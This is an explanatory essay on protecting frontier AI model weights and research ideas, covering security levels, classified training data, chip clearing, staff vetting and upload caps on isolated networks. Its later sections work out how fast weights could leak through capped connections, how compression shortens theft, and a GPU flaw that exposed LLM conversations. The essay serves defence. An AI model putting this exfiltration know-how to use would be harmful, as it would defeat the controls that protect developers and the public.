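A company can keep its model weights on a few servers, but it can't confine an idea that its researchers use every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind most language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They also cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers tried to get sensitive information just by looking at screens and desks, and succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts.

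Stolen weights are useful immediately. A stolen idea is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but that person can apply it to every later model.

One training method may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) to match RAND's five classes of attacker. Each level is a set of measures for the whole organisation, rather than for particular kinds of idea. The main measure is dividing knowledge into compartments, so that few people have all of it.

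The paper illustrates the levels with a fictional company that has found a way to train models with much less computing power than its competitors use. Dr Chen, who helps choose the company's training data, needs to know how the method depends on the data.

| Level | How the company divides its knowledge | What Dr Chen receives |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Any employee who logs in can read any team's research | The whole recipe |
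| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it | A summary from the head of the recipe team |
| ISL3 | Each compartment has a codeword and an access list, and software monitors transfers | A summary that leaves out the techniques, sent through a logged channel |
| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys | A summary that two people have approved, with a hidden mark that identifies her copy if it leaks |
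| ISL5 | The compartments are in separate shielded facilities and share no staff | A summary on a removable disk, handed over under a two-person rule; she doesn't know who wrote it |

ISL3 is probably the highest level that a company could apply to most of its research. At ISL5, a researcher can't belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields. Some of the cybersecurity specialists they consulted questioned whether soundproof and shielded rooms at the higher levels were worth the cost, while most of the experts with an intelligence background considered them essential.

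Some ideas give a company an advantage for only a few weeks before a competitor discovers them, but an ISL5 facility can take years to build. A company could justify the expense only if it expected a steady supply of ideas that stay valuable for much longer.

### Models that become more dangerous after grading

AI developers' published tiers depend on what a model can do, which developers find out by testing it. Suppose a company saves a checkpoint every day and tests for dangerous abilities every two weeks. The model is below the company's threshold on day 42 and above it on day 56. The company doesn't know when the model crossed the threshold, so it has to raise the grade of all 14 checkpoints saved after day 42.

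Earlier checkpoints may need protection too, because a thief could finish the training. If a $200 million training run is 90 per cent complete, the remaining computation would cost about $20 million. The thief would also need suitable data and a similar training method.

A model's abilities can improve even when its weights stay the same. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe prompting methods and connections to outside tools that make a finished model better at solving problems. A grade that was correct when assigned could therefore become too low. The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) addresses a similar problem. It recommends reviewing the information an AI system produces, at least whenever officials renew the system's authorisation, to decide whether the system needs a different security category.

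Raising a model's grade doesn't bring back copies that are already on less secure machines. It is safer to choose a grade before training, based on the planned amount of computing power and the abilities of earlier models, and lower it if tests show the model is weaker than expected. With this approach, the company would sometimes pay for protection it didn't need.

An asset's grade should also fall over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing power, and keeping the old model secret would achieve much less. A company could set a review date for each model, much as officials set declassification dates for documents.

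### Models trained on restricted data

A summary of a Secret report is also Secret, but it is less clear whether a model trained on the report is. The US federal regulation *§ 403.4 Derivative classification*, in the eCFR, defines derivative classification to include the "generation in new form" of information that is already classified, which is broad enough to cover a model's weights. If a document has several sources, other regulations in the eCFR require its author to list them all and use the latest of their declassification dates.

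Nobody can check a model's weights by reading them, as they could a summary. The weights may contain a whole passage from one report and nothing recognisable from another. Guo and Tomlinson point out that this makes it hard to prove that a model has not memorised sensitive information. They want operators to keep records that follow data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. Listing the files used in training is straightforward, but measuring how much each one influenced billions of weights is much harder.

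ISOO, the US office that oversees the classification system, issued guidance on AI in March (ISOO, 2026). The guidance forbids government staff to enter classified information into an AI system that is connected to infrastructure not approved for such information. It also advises agencies to find out whether a system keeps learning from its users, stays fixed after deployment, or takes in outside information without passing on what users tell it. It has no rule for marking a model trained on classified data.

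The Pentagon may soon need such a rule, because it is discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until now, models could read this data but not learn from it, according to The Decoder. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, sees a risk if staff with different clearances share one such model. A model trained on intelligence reports might reveal an informant's name to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

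Intelligence lawyers have faced a related question. Feldman (2026) explains in *The Collection Fallacy* that, without guidance, an agency that acquired a commercial model could arguably have "collected" all the personal data embedded in its training set. The agency would then have had duties to limit and oversee its use of data it had no practical way to pick out of the model.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that companies let a person use a model fine-tuned on sensitive documents only if that person may read every one of those documents. If 500 employees may read one collection and 300 may read another, but only 40 may read both, then only those 40 may use a model fine-tuned on both.

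Training a separate model for each level of access avoids this restriction, but *DOMBA* (2024) found in experiments that separate models can be much less useful, because each has less data to learn from. The number of models also grows quickly. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) recommends a specialised component for every combination of role and clearance level, so a company with four roles and five levels would have to train 20.

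DOMBA trains two models on different groups of documents and combines their predictions, so that a word is likely to appear only if both models give it a reasonable probability. A secret that only one model has learned is therefore unlikely to appear in an answer, but anyone who steals the weights still gets both models.

The simplest solution is usually to keep restricted documents out of the training data and let the model read them when it answers a question. The software can then check whether the user may see each document before giving it to the model. Every document keeps its own marking, and the company can withdraw a person's access immediately. If the company must train on restricted documents, it should give the weights the highest marking of any document it used.

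### Smaller models and the answers customers receive

Developers often distil a large model of their own into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. If the small model automatically inherited the large model's grade, they might be unable to sell it. This restriction would often be unnecessary, because the small model may lack the abilities that made the large one dangerous. A company could start the small model at the large model's grade and lower it after testing for both dangerous abilities and memorised secrets.

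Another reason for caution before publishing the small model's weights is that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. They also recommend keeping any model trained on sensitive research documents within the same security boundary as the documents. For example, an internal coding assistant trained on a company's private code shouldn't become a public product.

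The answers an AI service produces are harder to grade. At Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, staff who are unsure how to mark information from a classified computer must mark it at the highest level the computer is approved for. The marking stays until an authorised reviewer has checked the information. An AI service that produces 10 million answers a day couldn't follow this rule. If each answer took one minute to review, the company would need nearly 21,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

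Software could do most of this work. In October 2026, the Pentagon ordered a small trial, within six months, of an AI system to classify its documents, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, and its present methods often lead to errors and excessive secrecy. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce such errors but could also make new ones faster. He also warned that an adversary could piece together a secret from separately released information.

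*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) describes a US Army model trained only on unclassified, publicly released text. Its developers thought the model was very unlikely to reveal classified material, but they warned that any language model could combine harmless facts into something classified.

A blog post from Canisius, a US university, describes a hypothetical Top Secret model that checks the answers of a Secret one. If the checker found Top Secret information in an answer, the Secret model would have become Top Secret, and staff would have to take it offline and begin clearing the machine. A public service with millions of users could not accept even occasional interruptions of this kind, though a government could.

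Commercial operators should grade answers by their content, not by the grade of the model that produced them. They can check answers automatically, limit how many each customer receives, and protect the logs more strictly than any single answer, because a rival could use the logs to distil the model.

### A workable grading scheme

A company could give weights and checkpoints two grades, one for what the model can do and one for the data in it, and apply the stricter safeguard wherever the two grades differ. For example, a small model trained on patients' records might need only SL2 protection against theft by a rival, but strict limits on which employees can use it. A powerful model trained on public text might need SL4 protection for its weights even though anyone may read its answers. A single scale from Confidential to Top Secret would not show which kind of protection each model needs.

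The scheme depends on tests that can miss a dangerous ability, so companies should leave a margin below each threshold. It also works badly for research ideas, because a company can mark a document that describes an idea but not an employee's memory of it. For ideas, per-project access lists are more useful than another grade.

### Clearing a chip between users

A company with models at several grades would save money by running them all on the same accelerators. Cloud operators already share accelerators between tenants by giving each tenant part of an accelerator or a turn on it, though some tenants get a whole server. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a malicious tenant could break out of its own area and reach the underlying server or neighbouring memory.

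A tenant may be able to read another tenant's data without breaking out of its own environment. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that some graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a small working memory between programs. On an AMD card, an attacker's program could collect enough leftover data to reconstruct another user's conversation with a language model. The researchers did not find the flaw in Nvidia's processors.

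To clear a server, the operator therefore has to wipe its disks, overwrite the accelerators' memory, switch off the whole machine, and reinstall the firmware of the accelerators, network cards and baseboard management controller from a trusted copy.

US rules on classified equipment are much stricter about moving a machine to a lower classification level than reusing it at the same level. For reuse at the same level, overwriting the data is often enough. Before a machine moves to a lower level, staff must make the data unrecoverable, and they normally destroy solid-state disks. They also need to know about every component that can store data, so manufacturers supply statements that list each memory chip and whether it keeps its contents without power. One undocumented memory chip could keep an expensive accelerator in a classified facility permanently.

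Some classified sites use one computer for different classification levels at different times, a practice called periods processing. Between levels, staff remove the disks, clear the memory and restart the computer with another set of disks. This is manageable for a single workstation, but a cluster of 1,000 servers with eight disks each would need 8,000 disks replaced at every change of level.

Moving a server to a higher level is also risky, because the previous user may have altered the firmware to spy on the next user. An operator therefore has to check the machine before sensitive work as well as clear it afterwards.

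With these precautions, accelerators can reasonably alternate between ordinary customers and models that need protection from criminals, provided each user gets whole servers. Models that need protection from the most capable states should have their own accelerators, because such a state might know how to hide something that survives the reset, and the company would have to carry out every reset correctly.

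### Commercial chips as a reserve for the military

Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would allow much more sharing in an emergency. In a war, the military might have to retrain its AI systems quickly as conditions changed, and could run out of accelerators approved for classified work. In an April 2026 article for The Hill, reproduced in QOSHE's *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), she proposes that the military temporarily use commercial data centres under conditions agreed in advance. Software would separate the classified work from other work and make sure no data remained afterwards.

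The model for this is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. US airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies and in return can compete for the military's peacetime business. The government has called on the fleet three times, for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the evacuation of Afghanistan.

Carroll argues that accelerators in classified facilities could sit idle between crises. At $40,000 each, 10,000 spare accelerators would cost $400 million, or $80 million a year over five years, excluding buildings and power. A commercial reserve should be cheaper, although operators would want payment for staying ready and for turning away other customers.

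But at present, spy agencies would probably put any spare accelerators to work immediately, and could move them to urgent tasks in a crisis. In May 2026, the White House approved a $9 billion request for chips for the agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). A chip shortage had kept the agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks.

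Capacity is a stronger argument for a reserve. Carroll cites an estimate that companies invested $320 billion in AI hardware in 2025, far more than the military could match. Carroll says access to this hardware could let the military retrain an important model in days instead of weeks, but gives no calculation. The time saved would depend on preparation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that companies can't quickly upgrade commercial data centres for classified work, and ISOO's guidance forbids using unapproved systems, so officials would have to approve the sites, set up encrypted connections and rehearse the change long before a crisis.

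The proposal's main weakness is the risk of espionage. Carroll points out that Google already uses software to separate sensitive government data from other customers' data, but the government data is unclassified. Carroll accepts that software controls can fail and that foreign nationals may work in commercial data centres. Researchers have defeated the protections of current server processors with cheap equipment and a few minutes of physical access. In a conflict with China, Chinese intelligence would have strong reason to use an employee it had already recruited. An enemy would also have more reason to bomb the sites.

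The comparison with aircraft is weakest after the emergency, because an airline can see that a plane is empty before it carries passengers again, but an operator can't be as sure that a server is empty.

Reserving whole halls would be safer than sharing individual servers. An operator could build a hall with its own entrance, network and cooling, and rent it to ordinary customers in peacetime. In a crisis, the customers would leave, the operator would replace the disks and reinstall the firmware, and security-cleared staff would take over. The government would have to supply these staff or let companies keep some in reserve. After the crisis, the government would keep the disks and pay for any equipment it couldn't clear.

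Even then, the military should choose carefully which work to run on a commercial reserve. A model trained to recognise an enemy's current radar signals would be suitable, because it may be of little use to a spy a month later. Information that could identify an informant stays dangerous for decades, so it belongs in a permanently separate facility.

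## Whether commercial staff can be vetted like cleared staff

Even if the most sensitive models run on separate accelerators, people must house, operate and repair the machines. Governments investigate people before trusting them with such work, using records and legal powers that companies lack.

AI companies are trying something similar. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff, according to a Financial Times report cited in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. It also warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

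### What a government can find out

An applicant for a US clearance fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which covers past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, arrests, drug use and some psychological history. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview the applicant and people who know them. They can also search intelligence files, which might show that an engineer's former supervisor works for a foreign spy agency. A company would not learn this by checking the engineer's degree and criminal record.

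Private employers have much less freedom, especially in Europe. Germany is one of the stricter countries:

| | US government | Private employer in California | Private employer in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Wide-ranging, and a deliberate lie is a federal crime | Generally none about arrests without conviction or past cannabis use, and no medical questions before a job offer | Only those relevant to the job; an applicant may lawfully lie in answer to an improper one |
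| Records | Police, court, financial and intelligence files | Public records, and reports from screening firms with the applicant's written permission | Criminal records only where the job justifies it |
| Monitoring | Automatic checks of official records, plus monitoring of classified systems | Company devices and accounts, usually after telling staff | Monitoring software needs the consent of the works council, the elected staff body, where one exists |

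Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2017 that an employer could not secretly record an employee's keystrokes without a specific suspicion of serious wrongdoing. A company that wants to monitor everyone with access to model weights would therefore have to do so openly and agree the limits with its staff.

California law creates another difficulty by letting applicants ask for a copy of the report when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate their character. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that this rule can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A spy who reads the report learns what the company suspects. A company with its own investigators can avoid part of the problem, which may be one reason to hire former intelligence officers.

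### How long a clearance takes

Company employees wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. The Top Secret figure consists of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 for officials to decide.

Other official figures show shorter waits because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which uses this method, gives a wait of 148 days across all agencies for the highest-risk jobs in early 2026, against a target of 75. The data may also be inaccurate. GAO, the congressional watchdog, cites a 2023 review that found several intelligence organisations had not recorded their clearance times accurately.

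The agency that conducts most investigations says AI is cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But even if the investigation took no time, the average Top Secret applicant from a company would still wait 146 days for the other two stages.

About 80 per cent of government workers start work before the final vetting decision, after a preliminary check of their forms, fingerprints and the most useful records, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. That share comes from incomplete returns and includes many jobs that involve no secrets, so it doesn't show how quickly a company could fill a post with access to model weights.

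Vetting also continues after hiring. The government stopped ordering routine reinvestigations in June 2026 and now relies on continuous vetting, in which software checks records and alerts officials to events such as an arrest. The system covers about 948,000 company employees, according to ExecutiveGov. But the number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, and some of the people concerned are still in trusted jobs.

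### The five sensitivity levels

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to build their own version of this system. Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), from ordinary office access to the custodians who handle model weights. They leave the detailed definitions to a separate document, but the draft gives the main requirements:

| Level | Vetting | What the employee accepts |
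|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A private version of the SF-86, criminal checks and audits of computer accounts | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form, with deeper checks | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also giving notice of travel, and needing a second person's approval for critical actions |
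| SenL-5 | The same interviews, plus intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

The company rechecks everyone at fixed intervals, from every 18 months at SenL-1 to every 13 months at SenL-5. Checking the most trusted staff five months sooner adds little security. If a foreign intelligence service recruited a custodian just after a check, the next check would be more than a year away, so the company has to rely mainly on continuous monitoring to detect the recruitment.

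Under the draft, specialists in computer security, buildings, personnel and law share information about possible insider threats and can suspend an employee's access. NIST supports using personnel records for this because some insiders quarrel with colleagues or show lasting resentment before they act, though it warns about privacy. A company would need to tell these signs apart from ordinary complaints, or employees might stop reporting safety problems for fear of looking disloyal.

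The private form is harder to justify because every employee would fill it in, even those with no access to protected models. A close copy of the SF-86 would also include questions that California forbids. The state bans employers from asking about past cannabis use except for jobs that need a federal clearance, and a company's private scheme wouldn't qualify for that exception.

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and ask whether it can ever be sufficient for SL5. A later wording, the SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, drops that phrase and any mention of the private form, but makes much the same concession. It lets companies choose between the sensitivity levels and a formal partnership with the government, and says the partnership gives the strongest assurance but may need new legislation.

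### Researchers from many countries

Government clearances are almost always limited to citizens, so requiring them would exclude a large part of the AI workforce. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

A Commerce Department restriction in June 2026 showed what a ban on foreign staff would mean. The department told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later.

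US export law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California as exporting it to that colleague's country. Chip designers and aerospace companies manage this with technology control plans, which set out who may see which technology. Just Security recommends the same for AI companies, with checks that depend on a person's access. For most employees, companies would check only immigration status and government blacklists. Employees who test unreleased models for weapons knowledge would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts abroad. The few who can move model weights would face the strictest checks.

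This is fairer than judging people by passport, but it will still flag many innocent people. A researcher who visits her parents in Shanghai every year would be flagged for regular travel and continuing contacts there, and the Chinese authorities could threaten her family whether or not she is loyal. A company can't reject everyone in her position, because federal law forbids discrimination by national origin. The law makes an exception for jobs under a government security programme, but not for jobs under a company's own programme.

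The SL5 draft makes the problem larger than necessary. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a red zone (the protected area) without an escort, yet every office connected to the protected network must be in one. A laboratory with 500 researchers on that network would have to clear all of them as weight custodians or escort them all day. The later wording would be much more workable because it refers only to unescorted access to weight enclaves, the areas that hold the weights. Researchers rarely need to stand beside the servers, and the draft already bans them from typing code directly into machines there.

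### Builders, engineers and landlords

Many of the people who enter a data centre don't work for the AI company. Construction crews come through layers of subcontractors and change from week to week, so interviewing each worker and their referees would be impractical. They leave before any model weights arrive, so the danger is that one of them hides a device in a wall or cable duct. The company can reduce this risk by controlling deliveries, photographing each wall before workers close it and searching the finished building. Later repairs are harder to secure because the weights are then inside.

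The chip manufacturer's engineers are few, but they understand the machine better than their escorts do. An escort who sees an engineer plug in a laptop may not know whether it is testing the firmware or replacing it. The company could require engineers to use company laptops loaded only with approved tools. It would be difficult for the company's own technician to do the repair with the manufacturer's guidance over live video, because the draft bans wireless devices in red zones and allows the protected network no outside connections.

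For the landlord's electricians and plumbers, good design helps more than vetting. If the pumps and electrical switches are outside the red zone, the landlord's staff can maintain them without coming near a server. They could still cut the power, so a site that has to stay in service needs backup supplies that the same person can't disable.

### How many escorts a hall would need

Technicians who replace failed parts are the largest group of regular visitors. A hall with 100,000 accelerators might need 50 repairs a day. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on about 16,000 accelerators in 2024. At that rate, this hall would have 47 interruptions a day, though some interruptions need no repair.

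Suppose also that each visit takes two hours, including searches at the door, and that each escort spends six hours per shift with visitors and works 220 shifts a year. With one escort per visit, the site needs 100 hours of escorting a day, or about 17 shifts. Covering those shifts all year takes 28 employees.

| Arrangement | SenL-5 escorts |
|---|---|
| One escort for each repair | 28 |
| Two escorts for each repair | 55 |
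| Two escorts, with repairs grouped so that each takes half an hour | 14 |

The draft requires two authorised people in a red zone at all times. In a busy hall, a second escort may already be nearby, but in a quiet hall each outside technician would need two escorts.

Grouping the repairs also leaves equipment idle. If technicians visited each part of the hall once a week, a failed server would wait three and a half days on average, and about 175 servers would be out of use at any time. With eight accelerators per server at $40,000 each, that is $56 million of idle equipment, or 1.4 per cent of the hall.

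The company could also train its own technicians to SenL-5 and send them in pairs. About 55 people would then do the repairs and watch each other, instead of 55 escorts watching another 28 technicians.

Fifty-five escorts at an assumed $250,000 a year each would cost about $14 million a year, which is small compared with $4 billion of accelerators. Trusting the escorts is harder than paying for them. Requiring escorts is meant to protect the weights, but it gives 55 more people the highest level of access, and a foreign intelligence service would need to recruit only one of them to learn how the hall works.

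### Opening government vetting to companies

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the government help vet AI companies' staff through existing programmes for people outside government, such as transport workers. Germany already vets people in security-critical posts at some privately run facilities that provide essential services. In June 2026, a US presidential memorandum gave defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days to partner with willing companies, including by helping with vetting, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

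The government could keep its secret information to itself and tell the company only whether to grant access. Just Security points out that this would reduce the conflict with California's disclosure rules. But an applicant could lose a job without learning why, so the scheme would need an independent appeal.

Vetting capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since 5,000 AI workers would add only three or four per cent to the investigating agency's pending cases. The kind of check matters more. The US transport workers' card is open to permanent residents and holders of several work visas, which suits AI companies, but its background check mainly covers serious crimes, immigration problems and links to terrorism. It could expose a false identity but would probably miss a respected researcher whom a foreign service had recruited.

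Such programmes also work only if someone acts on the results. Officials at about 20 US airports failed to enforce their own screening rules, and some workers kept their badges for months after disqualifying notices, according to *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026). Even a full clearance can miss a spy. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two lie-detector tests while spying for Moscow.

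### Limiting what one person can do

The other reply is to assume that vetting will sometimes fail. After someone allegedly tried to record conversations at OpenAI, researchers called for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

Making theft require two people could reduce the risk more than vetting would. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 55 escorts has a one in 1,000 chance of working for a foreign service in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 5.4 per cent, and vetting that halved the individual risk would reduce this to 2.7 per cent. If the theft needed two people, the chance that the service had at least two among the 55 would be about 0.14 per cent, and they would still have to be on duty together.

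The calculation assumes that the service recruits each person independently, but a service that needed two people would set out to recruit two. Colleagues who approve each other's requests every day may also stop reading the requests. NIST suggests rotating the pairs, which makes collusion harder.

Automation can remove some of the temptation to steal model weights. Before a technician opens a server, software could move its work elsewhere, erase its keys and switch it off, leaving no readable weights. Afterwards, the server would have to pass a firmware check before receiving new keys. The technician could still plant a device, so someone has to watch or inspect the work. Automation also gives more power to the people who write the software, so a company should require two of them to approve every change.

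Companies can begin this work without new legislation and without excluding foreign researchers. Government vetting would be most useful for the few dozen people who could defeat these limits, such as custodians of model weights and the administrators who set the approval rules.

A trial could show whether government vetting is worth extending further. A government agency could investigate 300 consenting employees whom a company had already approved, and record how many it would reject and whether the reasons came from secret intelligence files. If it rejected none, the true rate would probably be below one per cent, and companies would do better to spend their money on limiting access. Several rejections based on those files would strengthen RAND's case, because no private investigator could have found that information. The company could also ask trusted technicians to try to copy a dummy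 key or plant a harmless device, first alone and then in pairs. If individuals often succeeded, the access limits would need fixing before anyone relied on them. If only pairs succeeded, the company would know which jobs most need government vetting.

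## Whether isolation and monitoring are compatible with commercial service

Two-person rules make it harder for an employee to steal a model, but someone who breaks in over the internet may not need an employee's help. The SL5 Task Force would therefore keep the network that holds protected models disconnected from the outside world. A commercial AI service sends answers to customers all day and regularly takes in new data and software, so few companies could isolate everything they run.

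### The isolated network and its weight enclaves

In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, researchers work in the outer part of the isolated network, and the machines that train, run or study a protected model are in weight enclaves further inside. A researcher outside an enclave can send the model a question and receive an answer, but can't open its files.

Enclaves run only tested and signed programs, so Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there. AI researchers often work by typing a line of code, looking at the result and changing the line, but an intruder with the same kind of session could type a command that copies the weights. Under the ban, if testing and signing each change took an hour, a researcher who needed 30 small changes would wait 30 hours, or nearly four working days. A company could reduce the delay by approving flexible tools in advance and letting researchers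 debug their code on a weaker model outside the enclave.

In the less restricted outer part, AI models may write and run their own experiments before anyone has fully reviewed the code, as long as the experiments stay on confined machines with few privileges.

The ban would probably hinder interpretability researchers most. They study how a model reaches its answers, so they need the weights, and they often don't know in advance what they are looking for. They also generate a lot of data. In a model with 100 layers and 16,000 values per layer, recording every value at two bytes each takes 3.2 megabytes per token. Recordings for a million tokens would be larger than the weights of a trillion-parameter model, so the researchers would have to analyse them inside the enclave and take out only the results.

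### How long a capped connection would take to leak a model

The hardware cap on data leaving an enclave still works if an intruder controls every server inside undetected, but it doesn't stop anyone from physically carrying out a disk. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) made the idea known among AI safety researchers, and gave it about a 60 per cent chance of being a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees.

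The shortest possible time for a leak is the size of the model divided by the outgoing data rate. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes (TB). A token of text takes about four bytes. If the cap is just high enough for the service's normal answers, the times are:

| Service | Tokens sent per second | Outgoing data per second | Time to leak 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
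| Internal research service | 10,000 | 40 kilobytes | About 19 months |
| Public service | 1,000,000 | 4 megabytes | Under six days |

A thief could also compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this could shrink them by a factor of 16 to 100. Even the lower figure would cut the 19 months to about five weeks and the six days to under nine hours.

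The cap is therefore useful for a model that only a company's own staff use and that produces modest amounts of text. It gives a large public service little protection by itself, because the company can't set it below the amount of data its customers need. The blog post *text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. A cap that allowed that much output would also let a thief copy out the whole model in one day. Images and audio make the problem worse, since a one-megabyte image uses as much of the allowance as 250,000 tokens.

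These worst cases assume that the thief uses the whole connection and customers receive nothing. A reader of the post objected that someone would surely notice if every request failed for 24 hours. A thief who used only 1 per cent of the public service's connection would need 19 months, or five weeks with sixteenfold compression. But the company can rely on these longer times only if its monitoring would catch a thief who used more than 1 per cent.

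Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit to each company. A company that wants a leak to take at least a year, even with sixteenfold compression, could send out only about 1,000 tokens a second. That would serve 20 people or AI agents at once, at 50 tokens a second each.

This is a serious restriction for the main kind of laboratory the draft covers, where AI models do most of the research. Ten thousand agents writing 50 tokens a second would produce 500,000 tokens a second, half as much as the public service in the table. Most of that text would have to stay inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave, combining results, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model carry it out. If 2 per cent of the text left the enclave, the outflow would be 10,000 tokens a second. The draft assumes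 that protected models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and calls for other controls where they aren't.

Commercial developers already use caps in a milder form. In May 2025, Anthropic listed limits on outgoing data among its protections against non-state attackers. In an announcement quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, the company said it expected the limits to become low enough that stealing weights undetected would be "very difficult", even for an attacker who had significantly compromised its systems.

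### Shrinking the answers

A company can also lower the cap by compressing its own answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested this on real chatbot conversations in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. They used a small language model to predict each token, so that predictable tokens took very little space. Versions of the model adapted to topics such as programming or fiction shrank the text to about a tenth of the size of a plain list of tokens. A server outside the enclave with the same small model could restore the exact text.

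With a cap ten times lower, leaking the model from the public service would take about two months instead of six days. But if a thief compressed the weights sixteenfold, it would again take less than six days.

The same team also tried a more drastic method, modelled on the game Twenty Questions. A weak model outside the enclave drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The strong model inside replies with ten bits, and the weak model revises its draft. If the public service answered 2,000 requests a second this way, the enclave would send out 2.5 kilobytes a second, and a leak would take 25 years, or about 19 months with sixteenfold compression.

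However, answers would often be worse. The tests used Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the weak model and Claude Opus as the strong one. On problems that only the stronger models had solved, asking ten questions let Haiku correct between 23 and 72 per cent of its failures on easier tests and between 7 and 38 per cent on harder ones. Much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 23 per cent with Opus's replies and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions. Opus was also given the correct solution, which it wouldn't have in real use. Rinberg and colleagues did not test advice or creative writing, where there is often no single right answer. A company might use this method for an especially dangerous model, but customers who pay for the best available answers would have little reason to accept it.

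### Training at several sites

Companies spread large training runs over several sites when no single site has enough electricity. Usually, each site trains on different data, and the sites combine their model updates after every step. At two bytes per parameter, an update to a trillion-parameter model is 2 TB, the same size as the weights. One exchange would take 19 months under the internal service's cap, so a cap low enough to prevent theft also prevents this kind of training.

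The draft doesn't allow direct network links between enclaves, and data too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange updates by disk once a day during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. If each training step took 20 seconds, each site would complete 4,320 steps between exchanges. In 2023, Google DeepMind trained small language models on groups of machines that typically exchanged updates every 500 steps. Nobody has shown that gaps more than eight times as long would work for a frontier model. The disks would also be worth stealing, so couriers would need protection.

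*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this limitation deliberately. A group of, for example, 128 accelerators would have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers questions in text but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors could then be more confident that a country was keeping an agreement to limit training.

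A company that wants both strict isolation and very large training runs will probably need one site with enough power for the whole run. Choosing such a site takes years, so this conflict is harder than the others to solve later.

### Data, updates and customers

The cap applies only to outgoing data, so training data can enter quickly once software and people have screened it for hidden attacks. A training set of 15 trillion tokens might contain 15 billion documents. If the software flagged one in 10,000 and each flagged document took a minute to review, reviewing them would take 14 people a year. The draft lets a company review only a sample if there is too much to review in full.

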